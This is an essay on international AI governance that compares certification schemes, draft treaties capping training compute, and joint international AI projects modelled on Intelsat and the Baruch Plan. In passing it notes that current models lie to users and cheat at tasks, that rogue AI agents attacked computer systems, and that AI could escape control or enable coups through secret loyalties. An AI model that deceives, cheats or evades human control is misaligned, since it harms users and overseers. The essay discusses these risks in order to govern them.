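Trager and colleagues took the idea from existing bodies, including those that oversee civil aviation and shipping. The most instructive may be the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It has about 40 members and no founding treaty. It began in 1990 by issuing non-binding recommendations, and it now evaluates countries and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious weaknesses. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a country placed on the list loses capital inflows worth 7.6% of its GDP on average.

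Certification would do more of the five jobs than any other measure here. It would check compliance, though only at the level of national regulators, and the threat of losing trade would give states a reason to keep their promises. Access to markets and chips would also be a way to share the gains.

The certification scheme's strength depends on who joins. Suppose a country gains 4 from lax rules and earns 20 from exporting goods made with AI. If certified countries buy 10% of those exports, it would lose only 2 by staying out, so it stays out. If they buy 40%, it would lose 8, so it joins. The scheme could therefore grow quickly after a slow start. But the United States and China would lose relatively little by staying out because their home markets are huge. Unless at least one of them joins, the founding members might hurt themselves more than the countries they want to influence.

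Customs officers would also have to know which goods depended on uncertified AI, which would be hard because a car designed with an AI system's help looks like any other car. Even good regulators can make mistakes, as the American aviation authority did when it was among the most respected in the world and approved Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019. Because the proposal covers only civilian AI, a state could also move its most dangerous project into a military programme.

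### Many forums or one?

The number of forums keeps growing. A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. The agenda broadened over that time, and the name changed from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. The Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

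China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025 with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Li warned that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies, and China presents the organisation as a way to help poorer countries share in the technology. The dialogue and the scientific panels barely address how to divide the gains from AI. The organisation could also give China more influence over standards, much as Pax Silica could strengthen American influence over supply chains.

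Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a global deal on AI, and has proposed a "Manchester Compact". In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain's relations with the United States, China and the European Union could make it an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. By 30 November he thought self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, which is an advantage. But the G20 works by consensus, so the compact will have to accommodate an American government that wants no new institutions for AI.

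Critics see this approach as slow and weakly enforced. Overlapping forums also allow forum shopping, in which a state goes to whichever body will give it the answer it wants. A government that dislikes a safety standard in one forum can support a weaker one elsewhere and truthfully say it is cooperating. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states benefit most from fragmentation, because weaker ones find it hard to form coalitions across many narrow institutions. Small countries also struggle to send experts to every meeting.

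Defenders reply that one central body could be worse. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that a loose set of institutions can adapt more easily than a single comprehensive one and make progress where agreement exists. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp thought a central AI body would have more political weight and make forum shopping harder, but might take years to build and then be difficult to change. They concluded that the details matter most, and that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

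Overlapping regulators can also catch each other's mistakes. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. If a single world authority had been responsible and had trusted the original approval, the planes might have flown for longer.

How much it matters that institutions are divided depends on what they are for. Two scientific panels that disagree are a nuisance, though the disagreement may be useful if one has missed something. Differing limits on dangerous training are a much bigger problem, because a developer can move to wherever the rules are weaker. States pursuing gradual diplomacy can tolerate considerable disorder while they collect facts and open channels, but they will need more unity if they ever reach binding caps.

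Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, argued in an October 2026 paper that major institutional change needs a crisis, so step-by-step cooperation may not achieve it without one. The events of 2026 partly support this. Rogue AI agents had already attacked real computer systems when the United States and China agreed on their channel, but the two countries agreed only to hold a dialogue and share warnings. If Chesterman is right, those attacks were probably too small to produce anything stronger.

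Nuclear history suggests that a crisis does not always lead states to build institutions in time. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and by then both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. With AI, the first real catastrophe might also leave nobody able to build institutions afterwards.

Small steps taken before a crisis can determine how quickly governments respond to it. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states took only five months to adopt a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. They moved that quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject the year before.

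## A treaty that limits frontier AI development

Researchers have drafted treaties that governments could use if a crisis made them willing to act. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote an early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the rules and infrastructure for a "Compute Pause Button". Both would cap compute, the processing power used to train an AI model. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and more of it tends to produce a more capable model. Compute is easier to control than software because it depends on expensive chips that only a few companies can make.

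### Why the limit would have to cover everyone

The most detailed draft treaty is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the claim that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Developers create a model by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Today's models still sometimes lie to users or cheat at tasks, despite their developers' efforts. If a superintelligence had the same faults, the country that built it would be in as much danger as its rivals, so that country would gain nothing by winning the race.

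A government can accept this argument without thinking disaster is likely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task. Nuclear regulators reject risks hundreds of times smaller.

A country that stopped alone would achieve little. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China paused too, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. As in a Stag Hunt, even a state that fears AI has a reason to keep racing unless it expects the others to stop too. A rule that covered every capable actor would remove that reason.

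If governments wait until the danger is closer, developers might cross the threshold before anyone notices, a problem MAIM's red line shares. Once a dangerous model exists, thieves can copy it and its owner can use it to design the next one. Governments would then have to police how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is far more intrusive.

This depends heavily on the claim about safety. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment in time has much less reason to want a halt, although a halt would also give governments time to deal with job losses, misuse and the risk of war.

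### The MIRI draft

Article I forbids the parties from developing superintelligence or allowing activities that materially advance its development. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely wait to see whether a system met that definition, so the parties would presume that anyone who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

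Article III would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The Council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

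The treaty is open to every country, but under Article XIV the Council can amend it without the other parties' consent. If India or France joined, it could be bound by terms it never accepted. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council reflects who builds frontier AI and can respond quickly.

Article IV sets the limits on training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No permission needed |
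| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The technical body reviews the code and data, American and Chinese inspectors approve the run in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

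These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Under the treaty, people could keep using those models but couldn't improve them much.

Articles V to VII deal with chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Each party would have 120 days to find and register its clusters. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but if inspectors couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Officials would track new chips from the factory onwards, and the parties would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside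 the treaty.

The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic rate, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. They would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could do modest training runs but would need years to do a forbidden one.

Articles VIII and IX restrict research because a limit on compute weakens as methods improve. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would produce a model that would take 243 times as much compute to train today. The restrictions cover research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Where the technical body prohibits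 a line of research outright, the parties could not fund, teach or publish it. Officials could interview researchers and track where they work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

The remaining articles mostly deal with suspected violations. Article X protects whistleblowers, offers them asylum and lets the Council order an inspection, which the host country must allow within 24 hours. Under Article XI, a party accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then demand closer monitoring, require the party to give up chips or call for sanctions.

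As a last resort, Article XII allows any party with credible evidence to sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware involved. That party must publicly state its target and its conditions for stopping, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. This is close to MAIM, but with a numerical threshold and inspectors to monitor compliance.

The draft is weakest on how the United States and China would deal with each other. Because the Council needs consensus to order an inspection, either country could block one on its own territory. Each would have to rely on routine monitoring, its own intelligence services and, as a last resort, Article XII. A nuclear power seems unlikely to honour a promise not to respond after foreign missiles have destroyed one of its data centres.

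### Pausing only when tests show danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that governments might find easier to sign. Development above a compute threshold could continue, but national AI safety institutes would test each model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make the developer pause. A government that doubts the danger would therefore lose little by joining unless the tests proved it wrong. The treaty would ideally cover military AI too.

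But the tests would have to be very good. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make them valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they quote the British institute's admission that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Suppose the tests catch a dangerous model nine times out of ten. If developers train ten such models and the errors are independent, the institutes have only a 35% chance of catching them all.

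A bad test result may not settle the matter either. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model can answer hard biology questions without being able to help a novice make a weapon. A government that wanted to continue development could dispute nearly any alarming result. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to prove that a model is safe. They accept that nobody can yet prove this fully, so a strict version of their rule would amount to a halt.

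Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, proposes a much higher cap. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for a ban on training above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, more than any developer had used when the essay appeared in March 2025. The count would include the compute used to train any larger model whose answers served as training data, so developers couldn't use distillation to get around the cap. A second cap would limit a system's running speed to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s, to stop AI from working too quickly for people to keep up.

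In this plan the United States would act first. It would ask companies to stop any training run above the cap, and indicate that it might lift the pause if other countries didn't follow. Within about a year it would require companies to register large training runs. It would then negotiate an international agency with China and the other countries that make advanced chips. The chips would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep running in large clusters.

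Aguirre concedes that a cap would have to be quite low to stop AI that could cause severe disruption. Below the cap, the main safeguards would be licensing and strict legal liability for systems that are all three of highly autonomous, general and capable.

MIRI's proposed ban starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a 2023 draft by Tolga Bilge at 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and Aguirre's at 10<sup>27</sup>. This thousandfold range suggests that people know very little about where the danger starts.

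All these numbers are also becoming outdated. MIRI's draft lets people run existing models freely because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. A year later, Amodei warned that AI had begun to help build its successors. A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict what the strongest existing models may do, and Scher and colleagues warned that this would get harder the longer governments waited.

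### How would the limits end?

Before a government signs a treaty, it will want to know how it can get out. The danger returns if the limits end too early, but limits that can never end may deprive the world of the benefits of safe AI and will tempt members to cheat. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies "relaxation conditions", the events that would allow the parties to raise a compute limit. It assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed, that some weaker states have not, and that the members' main reason to comply is their reputation.

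It judges each condition by four criteria, listed here in Finke's order of importance:

1. Accuracy, or whether the condition tracks the real level of danger, even when companies try to game it.
2. Sovereignty, or whether a state that changes its mind has a way out.
3. Verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
4. Precedent in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
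|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties choose a condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

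Several conditions for ending the limits would be open to manipulation. If the limits expired on a set date, companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Someone who wanted the limits to stay could stage an incident. If the limits lasted until a certain state joined a global AI project, that state could keep them in force by not joining.

Only preparedness, meaning progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope, scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a clear test. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

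Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A state could also leave on four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up. Four months is about the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre.

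This is sensible given how little is known, but it postpones the hardest question and gives an impatient state some leverage. A government that wanted to resume racing could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension.

MIRI's draft has the opposite problem because it has no end date and the Council can loosen it only by consensus. Whichever of the two powers was behind in AI could therefore keep the limits in place for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues would want to see years of success in alignment research, broad agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse before anyone lifted the limits. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but doubt that it would be long enough. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but this right would be of little use to a great power, because a departing state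 would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

### The case against a halt

The most obvious drawback of a treaty is that it would delay the benefits of better AI. Those harmed would include patients whom a new drug might have helped. MIRI's draft would preserve existing models and allow specialised ones. Aguirre argues that "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, could provide almost everything people want from AI. This may be too hopeful, because much of AI's usefulness comes from combining those qualities. Aguirre admits that greatly increasing one of them tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous.

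For now, countries that refuse to join are a smaller problem than they appear, because members could cut off their access to advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. China would have to be a member, however, because it has its own chip industry. Taiwan's disputed status is also a difficulty, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Controlling the chip supply would offer much less protection if researchers found ways to build powerful AI with ordinary computers.

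A more serious worry is that MIRI's draft would let members keep huge data centres, which would run old models or stand idle. At the rate used earlier, 100,000 H100s would pass the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in under three hours and finish a training run a thousand times that size in about four months. A state that decided to break the treaty could therefore move quickly, perhaps before the others agreed on a response. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild.

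They chose to keep the chips because they think inspectors can monitor them, and because governments are more likely to accept a treaty that lets them keep using AI. The Council could also limit how many chips members make each year. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. That would make it harder to break out of the treaty, but it would also tempt each side to shut down the other's clusters first in a crisis.

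The limits on research may be the hardest part for democracies to accept. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from a paper that Google researchers published openly in 2017. By one estimate, it cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of seven. MIRI's draft would have to suppress papers like that. American law has a precedent for this, having treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created since 1946. Whether this is compatible with free speech remains unsettled, because the government dropped a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* that might have decided the question.

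Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. They concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could escape notice. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and chips, but argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a much greater threat to freedom. This is a good reply, but only to people who expect superintelligence soon.

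### Who supports a halt?

Polls suggest that many people in Britain and the United States support limits on AI development. In January 2025 YouGov found that 60% of British adults favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than people. A Gallup survey that spring found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an American poll in which 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

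The institute campaigns for such limits, and its 64% includes both people who want a delay and people who want a permanent ban. None of these questions covered closed research fields or air strikes on data centres, so support for an actual treaty could be much lower. In July 2026 Finke still found little data from most other countries.

The institute also organised a public statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed within weeks. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

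As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China appears to have endorsed a moratorium. The United States asked the G20 in September to create no new institutions for AI, and in Shenzhen in November Trump opposed global rules. China is friendlier to international institutions, but its published plans aim to balance safety with development. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by mostly Chinese experts, recommends a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls. A two-member council that denied chips to everyone outside its treaty would be hard to reconcile with either position.

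Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet, and sketch a route that begins with much easier steps. The two countries would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, begin tracking chips and fund research on inspection methods. They would then open secure lines between senior officials and warn each other about very large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September 2026 is a small part of that second stage, but it does not require either side to announce upcoming training runs.

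## One joint international AI project

A treaty like MIRI's would leave each country with its own chips and researchers, so each would have to keep watching the others for signs that they were resuming development. A more ambitious idea is for rivals to build frontier AI in one project that they jointly own and control.

### Why build it together?

Partners in a joint project who share its results have little reason to race one another. *Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals for reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction, argues that a single project, protected by a global limit on compute, could study powerful AI without getting locked into a race.

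Suppose building superintelligence safely is worth 100 to whoever does it first, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Suppose also that six months of extra testing would cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%. If two countries race with equal chances and neither does the extra testing, each can expect 40. A country that tests alone might see its chance of winning fall from 50% to 10%, so it could expect only 9. In a joint project with equal shares, each partner can expect 40 without the testing and 45 with it, so they would test unless each lost more than 5 from the delay.

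A joint project could also do several of an institution's other jobs, because each partner's scientists would see the work and the founding agreement would settle how to divide the gains. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that is close to success has the same rationale, but it applies only to OpenAI.

These advantages depend on who joins. If the United States and its allies pooled their work without China, the project might just be a larger competitor in the same race.

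### Three models

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can.

Other proposals borrow from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, or from Intelsat, an organisation that Western governments and Japan founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argued for the Intelsat model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill then drafted a treaty on that model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

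| | MAGIC | A CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all states, perhaps starting with the United States and China | States that agree to share the costs | The United States and eight allies as founders; others can buy in |
| Voting | No rule proposed | One vote per state | Votes follow investment, with 52% for the United States |
| Gains | Members share them equitably | Results are public | Investors share the profits, and countries that obey the rules get 10% of the equity |
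| Access to models | A few vetted researchers | Scientists from many countries | Founders hold parts of the encrypted weights; others buy limited access |
| Outside projects | Illegal above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Legal | Need permission above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |

MAGIC would work in a heavily guarded facility with no internet connection, in a neutral place such as Singapore. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best available in 2023, and try to redesign them so people could understand them and limit what they do. They would move on to more capable models only after proving the current ones safe. The first products would be specialised tools, for example for medical research, which the project could share with every member at almost no extra cost.

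Hausenloy and colleagues admit several drawbacks to their proposal. One closed institution would probably make slower progress on safety than many independent groups. Safety research could also be dangerous to publish, because a technique that gets the same ability out of a smaller model might make a large one much more powerful. And the more countries send scientists to the laboratory, the harder it becomes to keep secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose that many countries join the ban on outside projects but few take part in the most advanced research. That makes sense for security, but most members could not see the work and would have to trust the countries inside, with no voting rules to protect them.

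CERN is a much looser model. Its members contribute according to national income, it does no military work, and it publishes its results. Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that a similar project could give safety researchers large amounts of compute and access to advanced models. Governments could agree to this fairly easily because they wouldn't have to decide who may build frontier AI, but for the same reason it would do little to stop a race.

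People also use the CERN name for very different plans. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, cited CERN in February 2025 when she announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", which are meant to help Europe compete.

### What the United States gained from Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States could have launched a satellite network alone, but it chose to share one. According to Forethought, Washington wanted a quick success in the space race and a system that reached developing countries before Soviet influence did. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. Imposing a system on other countries would have been poor propaganda, and the United States needed foreign governments' permission for ground stations anyway.

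The founding agreement gave each member a quota, which set its votes, share of ownership and contribution to an estimated $200 million in costs. These are the original quotas from the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), with contributions calculated from them.

| Member | Votes (%) | Contribution ($ million) |
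|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 122.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| France | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Australia | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9 | 19.8 |

The United States could win any vote on ordinary matters, which needed only a simple majority, but a meeting was valid only if members with another 8.5 votes attended. Important decisions, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes in addition to the American ones. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the United States also needed some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 if the members failed to agree within 60 days, and the three non-European allies could then supply the votes. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but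 not block them permanently.

The American veto was much stronger. All the other members together had only 39 votes, too few to pass anything important. States that joined later could take no more than 17% of the votes, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%.

The allies accepted these terms because they couldn't yet build a rival system. They received a return on their investment and free use of the inventions it funded, and their companies could compete for contracts. They also secured a promise to renegotiate within a few years. An interviewee for the COMSAT History Project, an oral history of the American company that managed the satellites, recalled that the main issue in those talks was whether to internationalise a body that had been "very much a creature of the United States". Newer members also complained. In *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference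 on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), Kuwait's delegates objected that if investment followed use, fewer than ten countries would control more than two-thirds of the shares.

The United States, the leading state, gave up control as it had expected to. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management from the American company to Intelsat itself.

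This is encouraging, but the promise was unusually easy to keep, because everyone had expected the American technical lead to shrink and the United States cared most about the early decisions. With AGI, the early decisions might determine everything that follows. A state that holds a majority while the project builds superintelligence may never need to renegotiate, and its partners would know this when they signed. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if it expects its dominance to grow.

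MacAskill's draft therefore gives the partners more protection from the start. The eight founders besides the United States are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which either already share intelligence with the United States or host essential parts of the chip supply chain. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The eight hold 15% of the equity between them. If all the equity carried votes, they and the United States would together have 67%, just over the two-thirds needed.

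The allies' position in the supply chain also gives them more bargaining power than they had in 1964, when the Americans didn't depend on anyone else's satellite technology. But AI has more military value than satellites did, and Washington may be less willing to share it. Forethought also wants the project to pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project gets far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. That would speed up AI in the short term. MAGIC takes the opposite approach, and someone who thinks the danger is already close should prefer it.

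China could buy into MacAskill's project but would not be a founder, on the assumption that the United States would not accept it as one. The original Intelsat did well without the Soviet Union, whose rival system appeared only in 1971 and stayed small. China is already a strong competitor in AI, so excluding it as a founder would carry a much higher risk of racing or war than excluding the Soviet Union did.

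*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* argues that a new organisation may take too long to build. It proposes leaving development to companies, encouraging people and governments around the world to buy shares in them, and protecting those shares from confiscation. This would spread the profits with little diplomacy, but a foreign shareholder would have hardly any say in how the company's home government used its AI.

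### The Baruch Plan

Governments have seriously discussed one joint project between rivals on a technology this dangerous. In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission on atomic energy, and the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare an American proposal. A panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, did most of the work. It included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

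Their report, published in March, argued that inspection alone would fail. Nuclear power and bomb programmes share many steps, so if countries ran their own plants, inspectors would have to guess what each country intended. The report instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants itself. Any national uranium mine or enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if a country seized the ones on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and still have plants on theirs.

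President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the UN in June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Under Baruch's version, countries would first accept the authority and its controls. Once these were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its remaining secrets.

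The Soviet Union proposed the reverse. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and negotiators would work out most of the controls afterwards.

Each side asked the other to give up its protection first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Both had good reason to worry, because Soviet spies had already obtained designs from the Manhattan Project, and in July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific.

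At the end of December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

Acheson and Lilienthal thought that Baruch's demands about punishment and the veto had made a difficult negotiation harder. They may have been right, but Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and probably wanted a bomb whatever terms he was offered. The US Senate might not have ratified the plan either.

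A joint AI project would face the same argument over the order of steps. China would not want to close its frontier laboratories while American ones were still running, and the United States would not want to hand over its best models before it could inspect China's. AI adds other problems, since private companies own most of the technology and thieves can copy a model, which they could not do with a uranium mine.

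Other differences are more hopeful. The American bomb posed little danger to the United States, whereas a superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten the country that built it. The United States also had a nuclear monopoly to give up in 1946, but it leads China in AI only by months.

Governments do not seem to fear AI as they feared nuclear war. Finke argues that they later accepted nuclear inspections, an unprecedented level of international control, because they strongly believed that nuclear war would be intolerable. President Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis had been at least one in three. Few heads of government have said anything comparable about AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI with successful arms control efforts and rates it as less favourable for coordination on most of eight dimensions. The ratings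 are one author's judgement, but they suggest that even the later nuclear treaties may be an optimistic guide to what is possible for AI.

### Is the world safer with one power, two or many?

If a joint project succeeded and outside projects stayed illegal, the joint project would have more power than any government. Some people see that as an advantage. When one actor is overwhelmingly strong, weaker ones know they would lose a war, and the strong one fears no rising rival and can usually get its way without fighting. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that American dominance after the Cold War was peaceful for these reasons.

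Scholars of international relations have never agreed on whether having fewer great powers makes the world safer. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that two great powers were safer than several. Each knows who its rival is and watches it closely, and neither depends so much on allies that a small partner can drag it into a war. Five powers form ten pairs that might fight, and their alliances can shift unexpectedly.

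Karl Deutsch and David Singer reached the opposite conclusion that year in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. They argued that a state with a single rival can devote all its hostility to that rival. If it faces four other states, it can give each only a quarter of its attention on average, and a country that opposes it on one issue may be a partner on another. An arms build-up also looks less threatening if it might be aimed at somebody else. They conceded that multipolar systems tend to break down in the long run, but expected tight bipolar ones to break down sooner.

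The historical evidence can't settle the matter, because there have been few such systems and nuclear weapons arrived at the same time as the bipolar one. Unipolarity also hasn't been peaceful for everyone. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro pointed out that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended, mostly against much weaker states. Waltz expected American dominance to be brief, since other countries would build up their strength to balance it.

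AI could remove that last check if the leader's advantage kept growing. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) considers a wide range of outcomes after somebody builds AGI, including one in which competitors soon catch up and current governments cope. In that case the project's dominance would be temporary. If competitors never caught up, the project's voting rules would work much like a constitution for the world.

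A joint project would also be an unusual kind of single power, because several states would share control of it. Those states would have less reason to fight over who builds superintelligence first but could still fight over who gives it orders.

### Who could take over the project?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a country. Anyone attempting a coup today needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow sent troops to take control, but the attempt collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that had replaced soldiers and officials would not refuse unless somebody had designed them to.

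Davidson and colleagues worry most about leaders who openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, insiders who build in secret loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the most powerful models. A joint project could make the third danger worse, because banning its competitors would ensure that nobody outside had AI of similar strength to resist with. But officials from several countries would be watching each other, and MacAskill thinks most of them would demand checks because each would fear losing power to the rest. A joint project therefore looks safer than a secret national one but may be more dangerous than several well-regulated companies.

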